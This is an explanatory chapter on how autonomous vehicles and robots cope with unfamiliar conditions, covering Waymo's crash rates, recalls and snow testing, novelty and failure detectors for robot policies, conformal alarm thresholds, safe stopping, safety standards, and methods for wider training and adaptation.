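Waymo responds to critics by citing its crash rate. It claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury, over the miles its cars have driven with no one at the wheel. If those figures are right, riding in these cars has prevented many injuries.

Waymo itself compared its cars' crash rate with what it calls statistically comparable human benchmarks. Analysts divide crashes by miles driven, for both the driverless cars and human drivers, and compare the two rates. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which human drivers to include.

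City streets have more crashes per mile than freeways, so a fleet that works mostly in cities should be compared with human drivers on similar streets. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are unless analysts correct for it. Crashes that injure someone are harder to leave unreported, so the injury figures are probably more trustworthy. Rivers and Potter both repeat the company's claim without giving the crash counts or the benchmark behind the percentages.

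Deaths are the most serious measure, but they are too rare to support firm conclusions. Human drivers would have caused only about one death over the distance Waymo's cars had driven by December 2025.

Pausing service in bad weather may also lower Waymo's average crash rate. A human benchmark includes people who drive to work through a flood, while Waymo can take its cars off the road. This makes passengers safer, but it means that a low crash rate reflects good choices about when to drive as well as good driving.

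### How a safer fleet can still be brittle

An average over millions of miles can hide very poor performance in a few of them. Over a distance in which human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have 18, according to the company's figures. Suppose that one mile in a thousand involves rare conditions, in which the cars are 50 times as dangerous as average human driving. Those miles would produce 5 of the 18 crashes, and ordinary driving would produce the other 13. The fleet would still have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

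There is no evidence that Waymo's cars are anywhere near that dangerous in rare conditions, but the published average could not rule it out. To do so, someone would have to count crashes separately for floods, power cuts and construction zones, and compare them with human drivers' crashes in the same conditions.

Many of the failures in this record also don't raise the crash rate, so a fleet can have excellent injury statistics and still fail in ways that matter a great deal to a city. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events of October and November, and none in its school-bus recall. A car that blocks a street during a power cut may hold up an ambulance without hitting anything.

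The recalls don't prove that the cars are dangerous. Thirteen entries into construction zones attracted far more attention than the ordinary crashes that the same cars may have avoided. A person choosing between a Waymo and a taxi with a human driver on a dry evening would learn more from the crash rate than from the recalls. But individual crashes still matter, whatever the rate. The NTSB and NHTSA are both investigating one from January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

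### A working safety process, or patching after the fact

Waymo's spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". There is a good case for this description. After the San Antonio flood, the company restricted its cars within the day. In June, it updated the whole fleet in about two weeks. In November, it took its cars off freeways in every state, although California's order covered only one. One car's mistake can also lead to a correction in thousands of cars, whereas a human driver's experience on a flooded road does not directly improve other people's driving.

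The number of recalls is also weak evidence against the company, because many recalls could mean either that the cars have many faults or that their maker looks for faults carefully and reports them.

The other reading is that Waymo fixes each failure after it happens and then waits for the next variant. In Phoenix, its safety committee began reviewing the first entry nine days after it happened, and by then five more cars had done much the same. The cars drove past signs in April and between cones in May, and both kinds of closure are ordinary on freeways. The DMV imposed its ban because earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones.

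Driving restrictions have contained problems more reliably than software updates have repaired them. A car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. But both the school-bus and the closed-lane problems continued after Waymo had updated every affected car.

Repairing faults one at a time could still succeed eventually if a few situations cause most of the trouble, but it works much less well against a long tail of rare ones. Smith's advice to Waymo takes this into account. He wants the company to explain after each incident what happened, why, and what it will do about that incident and "broadly similar and otherwise analogous incidents".

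### What the recall reports leave out

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in both recall reports from spring 2026. The closest thing to an explanation in either report is the "and/or" phrase about the Bay Area cars. The reports also don't identify which part of the software failed. It could have been a trained network or a rule that an engineer wrote, so these cases don't show that learning was to blame.

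Most of the situations were foreseen or foreseeable. Waymo had planned for dark signals, and Smith calls the conditions in the power cut unusual "but still foreseeable". Every company that sends cars onto a freeway knows about construction zones. But Waymo seems to have missed, at least in San Francisco, how an ordinary precaution would work when hundreds or thousands of cars needed it at once. Better training for the cars might not have closed this gap in fleet planning.

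It is also unclear how much of this applies to driverless cars in general, because nearly all the evidence comes from one company. Another company's cars might handle cones well and floods badly, or might have the same faults but not have driven enough miles for them to show up.

The most useful missing numbers are counts of failures or successes. For the power cut, Waymo gave the number of dark signals its cars got through but not the number of cars that got stuck. For the freeways, it gave the number of cars that entered closed lanes but not the number that passed construction zones correctly. Calculating a failure rate or testing whether a remedy worked requires both numbers.

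## Noticing the unfamiliar, stopping safely and asking for help

A robot that can't handle snow can still be safe on a snowy morning if it detects that the street is unlike its training examples, stays on the pavement and calls a person who is free to help. Any of these steps can fail. Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the flood but drove on, and in the San Francisco power cut some cars stopped and then waited for staff who could not keep up. Detection is often unreliable too, because current detectors work fairly well on tasks like the ones their designers tuned them on, but much worse on new ones.

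### How a program measures unfamiliarity

Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, means estimating while the robot runs whether the present situation is unlike its training examples. One common method measures distance inside the policy's network. Before the policy chooses a movement, it turns the camera image into a long list of numbers, its internal features. Engineers run the training images through the finished policy, record these features, and calculate their average and how they vary. While the robot works, a program calculates how far the current features are from that average, relative to their usual variation. Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance, and its square is

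D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the current list of features, μ is the training average, and Σ records how much each feature varies and which features tend to rise and fall together.

For example, suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. D² is about 4 if both are 2 above average, but 80 if one is 2 above and the other 2 below. Neither value is very unusual by itself, so the distance can reveal a new combination of familiar factors, as long as the network's features capture those factors.

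*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combined this distance with a check for inconsistent plans. VLAs that use action chunking often carry out only the first few movements of each plan, so the end of one plan overlaps with the start of the next. If the overlapping parts keep differing, the robot is probably failing. The team tested two VLAs on six real tasks, with about 80 attempts for each policy. The distance tended to work better when the robot kept repeating a failed movement, and the plan check tended to work better when the robot moved jerkily. Results for the combination ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, where 1 means that every failed attempt scored higher than every successful one. The combination added at most about 3 milliseconds to each decision. However, it can miss a robot that smoothly does the wrong thing, such as not following its instruction.

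Engineers can also look for unfamiliar situations by comparing several models, such as five copies of a policy that differ only in their random seed. All five have to fit the training examples, so they choose similar movements in familiar situations. Training doesn't force them to agree elsewhere, so a wide spread in their answers suggests that the situation is new. Underspecification makes a policy's behaviour in snow hard to predict, but it helps here by making the copies disagree. However, if all five have learned the same shortcut, such as "if the ground is white, go", they will agree on the wrong movement.

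Running five large models takes a lot of computation, so developers often draw several movements from one model and measure how much they differ, though this also takes time. In *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detectors for VLAs, π0 took about 1.5 times as long to produce ten samples as to produce one, and a related model took 2.2 times as long.

Detectors can also use prediction error. A separate program learns to predict the robot's sensor readings after each movement, and a large gap between the predicted and actual readings raises an alarm. Seligmann and colleagues consider such programs computationally demanding and noisy when they have to predict images, but predicting a single number is easier. If the parcel robot's wheels turn far enough to carry it 10 centimetres but it moves only 4, the program can detect that it is slipping, even if the camera can't distinguish black ice from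 wet asphalt. However, this method can detect the ice only once the robot is on it.

A variant called random network distillation works without predicting the future. Engineers create a network with random parameters and train a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs on familiar images. The second network's errors tend to be larger on unfamiliar images because it wasn't trained on them.

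### Unfamiliar does not mean about to fail

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran OpenVLA 1,400 times in simulation after changing one of seven factors, such as the camera, the lighting or the layout of objects. It succeeded in 751 of the runs, so a robot that stopped whenever something looked different would have abandoned more than half of them unnecessarily.

Their novelty detector flagged 85 percent of the changed scenes and 6 percent of the unchanged ones. It flagged every scene with a changed camera but only 61 percent of those with a changed layout. Its training on other tasks had included examples of all seven kinds of change, so it would probably do worse on a kind nobody had thought of.

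Some developers therefore try to predict failure directly. *SAFE* trained small networks on a VLA's internal features during successful and failed attempts. When one of the VLAs was failing, its features tended to fall in the same region whatever the task, so a detector might recognize failure even in a task it wasn't trained on. On held-out simulated tasks, the better version scored 78 on average, where 50 is guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking of failures above successes. Other methods scored lower, with 71 for the spread among ten sampled movements, 67 for Mahalanobis distance and 66 for random network distillation.

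An alarm also has to sound before the robot fails. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to label the moment of failure in videos of robot attempts, then trained a detector called VLA-TuG only on what happened before that moment. The table gives the percentage of failures that each detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. A detector that guessed would score at most 20.

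| Detector | Tasks from training | A skill absent from training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71 | 16 |
| Ordinary (Euclidean) distance | 69 | 19 |
| *SAFE*, version with memory | 63 | 30 |
| VLA-TuG | 68 | 39 |

The distance methods were the best on familiar tasks but no better than guessing on new skills. They measured whether the current features were closer to past failures or to past successes. With a new skill, successful and failed attempts are probably both far from anything in the records, so comparing the distances is of little use. VLA-TuG did better on new skills but still missed most failures. On a real robot, its score fell from 48 on familiar tasks to 26 on new ones.

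### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these detectors produces a score, and engineers have to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. They can use conformal prediction to set this threshold so that errors stay below a chosen rate.

Suppose the parcel robot's makers have 99 successful crossings that they did not use to build the detector, and they want false alarms on at most 5 percent of successful crossings. They run the detector on all 99, record the highest score during each crossing, and use the 95th lowest of these scores as the threshold. On a new crossing, any score above the threshold raises an alarm.

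If the new crossing is successful and comes from the same mixture of conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent. This chance is the same for any network, but a poor detector will miss more failures.

The argument fails if the new crossing isn't like the other 99. On the first snowy day, the alarm might sound on every crossing or on none, and the calculation can't determine which. The guarantee limits false alarms on ordinary days but doesn't ensure that the detector will notice snow.

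*SAFE* uses a version of this method in which the threshold changes during a task, and *FailureSpot* (2026) does the same with a detector trained on labels for individual moments. Both set the threshold using successful attempts at familiar tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues tested such thresholds on unseen tasks, repeating their experiment 14 times with different tasks held out. The usual conformal thresholds kept false alarms below the target in at most 21 percent of the repetitions.

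Even on familiar tasks, one of the usual methods met the target in only 57 to 71 percent of repetitions. Some misses are expected, because the standard guarantee is for the average over many sets of held-out cases, and a single set can easily give a threshold that is slightly too low.

Podolinsky and colleagues instead chose thresholds meant to limit both false alarms and missed failures. In the repetitions where their method produced a threshold, false alarms on unseen tasks stayed below the target 40 to 86 percent of the time. For most targets, the method produced no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions, because the detector could not meet both limits. A maker would benefit from learning that its detector falls short before putting the robot on a street.

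### Robots that ask which bowl

Conformal prediction can also determine when a robot should ask a question. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a language model proposed four next steps for a robot, and the researchers added "an option not listed here". The model then gave each option a probability. For example, if someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the options for both bowls might get a high probability.

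The team collected 400 scenarios with known correct answers and recorded the probability the model gave each correct answer. They set a threshold low enough that the correct answer would pass it in a chosen share of new scenarios, such as 85 percent. The robot carried out an option if it was the only one that passed, and asked a person to choose if several did.

In an office kitchen, a robot using this method chose a correct plan in 87 percent of trials and completed the task in 76 percent, compared with 62 and 51 percent without help. It asked for help in 67 percent of trials. In a longer task of sorting toy food, it succeeded in 74 percent of trials, close to the 75 percent target, but needed help at least once in 92 percent. With a weaker language model, the system still met its target in a test without a physical robot, but it requested help 86 percent of the time.

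These numbers come from a 2023 model, and a robot using a better one would probably ask for help less often. The experiment tested ambiguous instructions more than new situations. If a scene is unlike the 400 scenarios, the model can assign high confidence to a single wrong option, and the robot will act without asking. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the plan. Failures in carrying out plans explain most of the gap between 87 and 76 percent.

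### Why no detector can catch every kind of novelty

Better engineering can't remove all of these limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method that learns only from familiar examples can come close to the best possible detector in every case, however many examples it gets.

One obstacle is that a familiar situation and a new one can produce the same input. Suppose a certain dark, shiny image of a road can mean either wet asphalt, which was in the training data, or black ice, which was not. In one city, 1 percent of such images show ice, and in another, 99 percent do. The best detector for the first city labels the image familiar, and the best one for the second labels it new. Each is wrong 1 percent of the time. But the training examples show only wet asphalt and are the same for both cities, so any method will produce the same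 detector for both. If that detector always gives this image the same label, it will be wrong 99 percent of the time in one of the cities.

Detection can be impossible even if new situations never look exactly like familiar ones. A detector has to classify every gap between its training examples as familiar or new, and for any classification there is a possible world that fits all the examples but in which the classification is wrong. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that it remains true without that limit, even if the method can keep collecting examples for as long as it needs. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang's team proved similar impossibility results for methods that drop the threshold and only rank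 situations by novelty.

Extra assumptions can make detection possible. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is possible if every new situation differs from every familiar one by more than a known distance. The detector can then treat anything within that distance of a training example as familiar and flag everything else. If the familiar situations also lie within a limited region, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. Detection is also possible if new and familiar situations never coincide and the familiar ones become rarer smoothly towards the edge of their range instead of stopping abruptly.

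The number of examples needed can be impractically large, though. If familiar situations span ten times the known distance in each of two features, about a hundred well-placed examples will roughly cover them. With 20 features, it would take about 10²⁰ examples. Detectors work in practice partly because networks compress images into features where familiar situations take up much less room.

A snowman on a dropped kerb is probably different enough from everything in training to satisfy the distance assumption. Black ice looks too much like wet asphalt to satisfy it if the robot only has a camera, and more images won't change that. A wheel-slip sensor would, because the two surfaces give different readings. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. For a robot's makers, the choice of sensors can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

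### Most alarms are false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if new situations are rare. Suppose 1 moment in 10,000 is truly new, and the detector catches 95 percent of new moments but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of ordinary ones. In 10,000 moments, there will be about one real alarm and 500 false ones. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of moments that are new, T is the share of those that the detector catches, and F is its false-alarm rate. Here that comes to 0.19 percent, or one alarm in about 530. In a laboratory test where half of all cases are new, the same detector would be right in 95 percent of its alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58 to 71 percent of their alarms would be real, but failures are much more common in their tests than they should be in a product on sale.

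Remote assistance means a person at a distance answers a robot's questions or guides it when it is stuck. Its cost depends heavily on false alarms. If the detector checks once a second and 5% of checks produce a false alarm, a robot will raise 180 false alarms an hour. If each takes a person 30 seconds to handle, one robot needs one and a half people, and it would be cheaper to have one person steer it the whole time.

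With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, one person could in theory look after about 30 robots. If the detector still caught 95 percent of unfamiliar moments, about 9 percent of alarms would be real. It would probably catch fewer, because raising the threshold to avoid false alarms also makes the detector miss more. The lowest false-alarm target that Podolinsky and colleagues tried was 10 percent of successful attempts.

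Counting moments separately exaggerates the workload, because one odd shadow can set off twenty alarms in a row, and a person can deal with all of them at once. Counting crossings is more realistic. The fleet makes 1,000 crossings a day, four of them new in some way. If the detector catches 95 percent of new crossings and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of ordinary ones, staff will get about 54 calls a day, 7 percent of them for new crossings. At two minutes each, the calls take less than two hours a day.

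On the day of the first snow, when every crossing is unfamiliar, the same detector would produce 950 calls, or about 32 hours of work. Hiring enough people for that one day would be wasteful. Because all the calls have the same cause, it would be better for staff to answer them once for the whole fleet, for example by telling every robot to stay at home. This requires software that groups similar alarms and a person with the authority to stop the service.

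False alarms can also make the help worse, because someone who has dismissed 500 in a row may well dismiss the next one without looking carefully. The helper usually sees the street through the robot's own sensors, so anything the cameras miss, such as the clean glass of a Chicago bus shelter, is hard for the helper to notice.

### A language model as a second opinion

A second, slower check can remove many false alarms before they reach a person. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for drones. A small language model turns a description of each scene into a list of numbers, which a program compares with lists from ordinary flights. If none are similar, a larger language model assesses whether what is new in the scene is dangerous. A drone should not land on a burning rooftop, for example,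 but an unusual object beside the landing area may not matter.

When GPT-4 reasoned step by step about written scenarios involving an air taxi, it recognized 89 percent of the dangerous oddities and wrongly treated 10 percent of the harmless ones as dangerous. When it answered immediately, it recognized 65 percent of the dangerous ones.

If a language model did equally well on the alarms from the 1-in-10,000 example, it would cut the 500 false alarms to about 50. Staff would have far fewer alarms to check, but fewer than 2 percent of those left would be real. The two checks together would also catch only 85 percent of new moments, down from 95 percent. Current models are much better than GPT-4 and would probably produce fewer false alarms and misses.

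The drone's planner, designed by Sinha and colleagues, continually plans routes to safe places, such as a field and a car park. When the fast detector raises an alarm, the larger language model needs time to choose one, so the drone follows a path from which it can still reach any of them, which usually means slowing down. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the place the model chose, compared with 23 percent of the time with a planner that ignored the delay.

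The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. When the team timed real requests, GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to reason through a scene. A drone can hover for that long if its battery allows, but a robot in the middle of a road can't safely wait.

### When stopping is the wrong thing to do

A robot's minimal risk condition is the safest state it can reach when it can't continue its task. For road vehicles, BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of "a collision or other loss". The definition from the engineering body SAE, which the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) repeats, mentions only crash risk. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue for a broader definition of safety, partly because robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped to avoid a crash got in the way of emergency crews.

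Whether stopping in a traffic lane is acceptable depends on the alternatives. An analysis from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) compares what a working driving system could do in the circumstances with what the vehicle in question can do. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no system could reach the hard shoulder, so stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on is the best available result. By the same reasoning, a car that stops in the lane only because its software can't handle the situation has done worse than a working system could.

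The international standards body ISO classifies the manoeuvres that bring a vehicle to such a stop. Its standard 23793-1 gives test procedures for the two simplest, stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane, but a car that passes both tests can still stop where it blocks other people.

The parcel robot should check for unfamiliar conditions before it leaves the pavement, because waiting in the road is dangerous. It could test its grip there by braking briefly, and set off only if the gap in traffic is long enough for it to turn back at half speed.

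In a kitchen, the safe action can change from one second to the next. If a robot becomes unsure while reaching for a pan of hot oil, it can stop. Once it has lifted the pan, freezing would leave hot oil at the height of a child's head, and cutting the power might make the arm drop the pan. The robot should instead put the pan down on a stable surface, turn off the heat and then call someone. Before lifting the pan, it should check that there is somewhere to put it.

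Putting down a pan takes some skill, and the robot has to do it in the same conditions that set off the alarm. If steam has fogged the camera, the policy may also have trouble finding the worktop. Makers can reduce this risk by keeping the fallback simple. For example, the robot could record the hob's position before lifting the pan, then retrace its movement using only its joint sensors. This would work in steam, but not if someone had put something on the hob in the meantime.

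### What the standards ask a maker to argue

Two standards deal with hazards that nobody has identified. One is ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which covers road vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken, for example because a camera can't see through glare or because the designers left something out of the specification. The standard classifies situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Makers must reduce the risk from known hazards, search for unknown ones, and evaluate how much risk from unknown hazards remains before deciding whether the system is ready for release. They must also keep looking for problems once it is in use.

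UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The standard lists many things that the argument should address, but doesn't prescribe a particular test or number of miles. Makers also have to define measurements that would reveal, during operation, that one of their assumptions was wrong.

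For the parcel robot, part of the argument might go like this. About 0.4 percent of crossings are new in some way, according to the fleet's records. The detector misses 5 percent of those, so 1 crossing in 5,000 involves something new that the robot doesn't notice. If 1 in 100 of these leads to a collision, a fleet that makes 1,000 crossings a day will have one such collision about every 500 days. The maker would then have to argue that this rate is acceptable, and also count the collisions that happen after the alarm has sounded.

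Each number in this argument needs evidence, and the 5 percent is the hardest to support. Nobody can measure how often a detector misses situations that nobody has thought of, so makers have to measure it on ones they know. The fairest way is probably to leave out a whole category, such as all snow or all animals, when building the detector and setting its threshold, and then test it on that category. Podolinsky and colleagues did something similar by leaving out one skill at a time. A maker who tested only on new examples of familiar categories would get a much lower miss rate, so an assessor should ask which kind of test the maker used.

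## Wider training and adaptation on the spot

A parcel robot that detects snow and stays at home is safe, but to fetch the parcel it has to be able to drive on snow. Engineers have tried to make robots competent in unfamiliar conditions by varying their training more widely, having them adjust while they work, and putting a general reasoning model in charge. Adjusting to the ground has produced some of the best test results, but mostly in walking robots that could slip without serious consequences.

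### Random variation in a simulator

Domain randomization means changing a simulator's settings at random while a policy trains in it. For each practice run, a program draws a new friction, load, motor strength or lighting from ranges that engineers chose. Training then looks for the policy π that maximizes the average score

E_ξ [R(π, ξ)]

where ξ is one set of drawn settings, R is the score the policy earns under them, and E_ξ is the average over all draws. Engineers hope that the real world will fall inside the ranges, as if it were one more draw.

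Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tried this on vision. They rendered simple objects with random colours, patterns, lights and camera positions, without trying to make the pictures realistic, and trained a network to locate the objects. The network was accurate to about 1.5 centimetres on real photographs.

Random variation can also help with disturbances that nobody put into the simulator. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a program that widened the ranges of variation whenever the policy did well. The real hand could still turn the cube when researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied two of its fingers together or draped a blanket over it. These disturbances probably changed grip and finger movement in ways the ranges roughly covered. The hand wasn't reliable, though, and solved the hardest scrambles only 20 percent of the time.

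Wide training ranges make a policy cautious if it can't detect which conditions it is in. Suppose the parcel robot trains with friction from 0.1 to 0.8. At 1.5 metres per second, it needs 1.15 metres to stop at the low end and 14 centimetres at the high end. A policy that can't estimate friction and must never overshoot has to start braking 1.15 metres before every kerb, even in July when there is no ice.

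### Generated snow, floods and elephants

In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates scenes that randomizing friction doesn't produce, such as a flooded street. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned to generate interactive three-dimensional environments from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce the camera images and matching lidar distance readings that its cars would record.

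Engineers can make the simulated car drive differently from the real one, to find out what would have happened if the real car had not yielded. They can also move the other vehicles, change the traffic lights, or set the weather by typing a description of it. The model can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would record in the same place.

The demonstrations include a palm-lined tropical street covered in snow, a cul-de-sac under standing water with furniture floating in it, and an elephant. Waymo's fleet did not need to have encountered any of these, because the material came from Genie 3's videos. The company uses simulation to prepare its driving software for rare events and test it before it encounters them on the road.

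It is not known whether the generated scenes have improved the driving. The Decoder pointed out that Waymo announced the model without benchmark results or independent evaluations, and no one seems to have published a comparison of the software with and without this practice. Nine months after the announcement, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, as Campbell reported. This is only weak evidence against the tool, because Waymo hasn't said whether those cars' software had practised on generated floods.

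A model trained on videos may also generate a convincing picture of a flood but could easily get the water's depth and force wrong. The car most needs to learn about these because they determine whether it can get through. Camera and lidar data can show snow but not how the tyres grip it, so engineers need a physical model of the car to simulate grip. Someone has to decide what the car should do about the elephant before a simulation can score the car's response.

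A world model can produce details that an engineer didn't think of, such as floating furniture when the engineer asks for a flooded street. This weakens the common objection that simulation covers only what someone thought to simulate. But an engineer still has to ask for the flood, and before the Chicago crashes, few would have asked for a very clean bus shelter. Another program could cover more situations by writing requests at random or taking them from accident reports, but this would still leave out anything that neither the program nor the videos contain.

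### How Waymo planned for snow

Preparing self-driving cars for even one previously unforeseen condition, such as snow, can take a lot of work. Waymo (2017) says it began cold-weather tests in 2012. Yet *Is Waymo ready for winter?* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that snowy conditions often make up less than 5 percent of the company's driving data, and rarer snowy conditions only a fraction of a percent. To collect more, Waymo took its cars to Michigan's Upper Peninsula, upstate New York and California's Sierra Nevada, and it added to the data with simulation.

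To keep the sensors working in snow, Waymo added tiny wipers to the roof lidar and stronger heaters to defrost all the sensors, according to Hawkins. Its fifth-generation system could handle light snow, and the company designed the sixth for severe winters. Waymo (2026) describes new radar algorithms for rain and snow, and says that lidar and radar can fill in when a camera's view is limited.

The car then has to estimate its grip. Waymo says its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and also uses what the car "feels" and how other road users behave. Frances Zhu, a robotics professor at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword that black ice is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors" (*Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*). But a car that slips on it can send the location to the rest of the fleet.

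Waymo's snow testing depended on the weather. The company began driving in Denver in September 2025, before the city's hottest, driest winter in nearly a century. A Waymo spokesperson told Westword that the cars had learned from storms elsewhere. In March 2026 the company released footage from six locations. PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026) notes that the Philadelphia clip shows a lightly dusted, freshly ploughed street, while the cars in New York, Denver and Detroit faced tougher conditions.

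By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, which is useful for training but not enough to show that its cars are safe in snow. If the total were 50,000 miles without a crash that injured anyone, the rule of three would only exclude rates above about 60 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers have at most a few per million. Test drivers may also have prevented crashes by taking over.

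The tests also revealed problems that have little to do with driving. The cars could get around snowbanks, but one might block a passenger's door. According to PhillyVoice, Waymo said passengers could tap a button to make the car pull ahead, or contact staff for help.

### Where the cars drive in snow

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Denver in September 2026. The city gets far more snow than Nashville, previously the coldest place Waymo served. A typical winter brings Denver about 56 inches and Nashville less than five, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. The company did not say whether the cars would carry passengers in snow. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) doesn't mention snow, although Axios (2026) reports that the Denver cars have heated sensors and other equipment for snow and ice.

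Driverless tests began in Detroit in October, Kast and Grainer (2026) reported in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*. A month later, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) still described the region's snow and ice as a test to come. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public count of driverless trips in snow in either city. Waymo has clearly planned for snow, but the winter of 2026 will be the first real test of a public service in a snowy city.

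TNW reports that European Union regulators approve weather limits as part of a self-driving car's operational design domain, and that a car reaching one of those limits has to bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Waymo, which plans to start a service in Munich in late 2027, would therefore have to agree with regulators on the winter weather its cars may drive in.

### How many such programmes a home robot would need

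About 14 years passed between Waymo's first cold-weather tests and its first public rides in a snowy city, though the company was mostly working on other things. Even so, no maker of home robots could afford a programme close to this size for each unusual thing that can happen in a kitchen.

Suppose homes produce 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, and the second most common happens half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Programmes for the 100 most common kinds would cover 53 percent of occurrences. Adding programmes for the next 900 kinds would raise that by only 23 points, to 76 percent. The numbers are invented, but any long tail has similar diminishing returns.

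The maker needs far fewer programmes if one ability covers many situations. Spilled oil, soap and wet tiles all reduce grip, so a robot that can estimate its grip doesn't need a separate programme for each. Training in more homes can also improve performance in new ones, as it did in the π0.5 trials, without anyone planning for every piece of furniture. Neither helps much with a burst pipe, because the robot has to do something different, and doing the same task more carefully isn't enough.

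### Estimating the ground from the last half second

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a method that lets a walking robot infer what it is walking on. They trained it entirely in simulation, in two stages.

In the first stage, the simulator supplied 17 numbers that a real robot would not have, describing conditions such as friction, the load on the robot's back and the strength of its motors. A small network compressed them into eight numbers, called z, and the policy learned to choose movements using z and the positions of the robot's joints.

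A real robot can't look up the friction, so in the second stage another network learned to estimate z from the robot's last 50 states and commands, which cover half a second. Training minimized the squared error

‖ẑ − z‖²

where ẑ is the estimate. This works because the same command produces different movements on different ground. If a leg pushes back and the foot slides further than usual, friction is probably low.

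On the real robot, the policy issued commands 100 times a second and received a new estimate ten times a second. The robot walked on sand, mud and tall grass without a failure in the team's trials. It went down the steps of a hiking trail in 70 percent of attempts and crossed a pile of pebbles in 80 percent. The simulator had no steps, sinking ground or vegetation.

In simulated tests, RMA succeeded in 73.5 percent of runs. A policy trained on the same random variation, but limited to one way of walking in all conditions, succeeded in 62.4 percent, and one given the true conditions succeeded in 76.2 percent. RMA's estimates of the conditions therefore provided most of the benefit of having the true values, without the excessive caution that training on wide ranges can produce.

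Both networks stay frozen while the robot walks, so it learns nothing permanent and only works out which practised condition is most like the present one. Training covered friction from 0.05 to 4.5, which includes the 0.24 for fresh snow, so a robot could adjust to snow even if nobody had thought of it. It would be much less likely to adjust to a plastic bag wrapped around a foot, or anything else whose effect on its legs no combination of the 17 numbers can match.

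Half a second is also a long time on a road. At 1.5 metres per second, the parcel robot would travel 75 centimetres before all of its recent history came from the new surface. It could start adjusting sooner, but it might already be past a small patch of ice.

### A damaged robot looks for a new gait

RMA adapts to conditions that the simulator can describe. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) studied a case where the robot has no information about what has changed and has to experiment. They damaged a six-legged robot in five ways, including removing a leg, and had it find another way to walk.

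In preparation, a program searched for many different gaits in a simulation of the undamaged robot and sorted them by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. Five levels for each of six legs gave 5⁶, or 15,625, categories. The program kept the best gait it found in each, about 13,000 in total.

After the damage, the predicted speeds were no longer reliable. The robot tried a promising gait, measured how far it got, and updated its predictions for similar gaits. If a gait that relied on the broken leg was slow, the robot also lowered its predictions for other gaits that relied on that leg. It stopped searching when a gait it had tried reached at least 90 percent of the highest speed predicted for any other.

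Trying all 13,000 gaits at five seconds each would have taken 18 hours, but the robot typically found a working gait in less than two minutes. It did so without diagnosing the damage, and the researchers didn't have to plan for each kind. The method required a large stock of different gaits, a quick way to measure success, and a floor where falling over did no harm.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

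More recent work applies the same idea to VLAs. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described a model that improved by practising tasks such as making espresso. A person took over when the robot was about to make a mistake. A second network learned to predict how close the robot was to success at each moment, and the model was then trained to favour movements that brought it closer. On the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failures.

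The robot collects its attempts first, and engineers retrain the policy afterwards. A robot that struggled with snow on Monday might do better on Thursday, but the method doesn't help the robot the first time it crosses snow.

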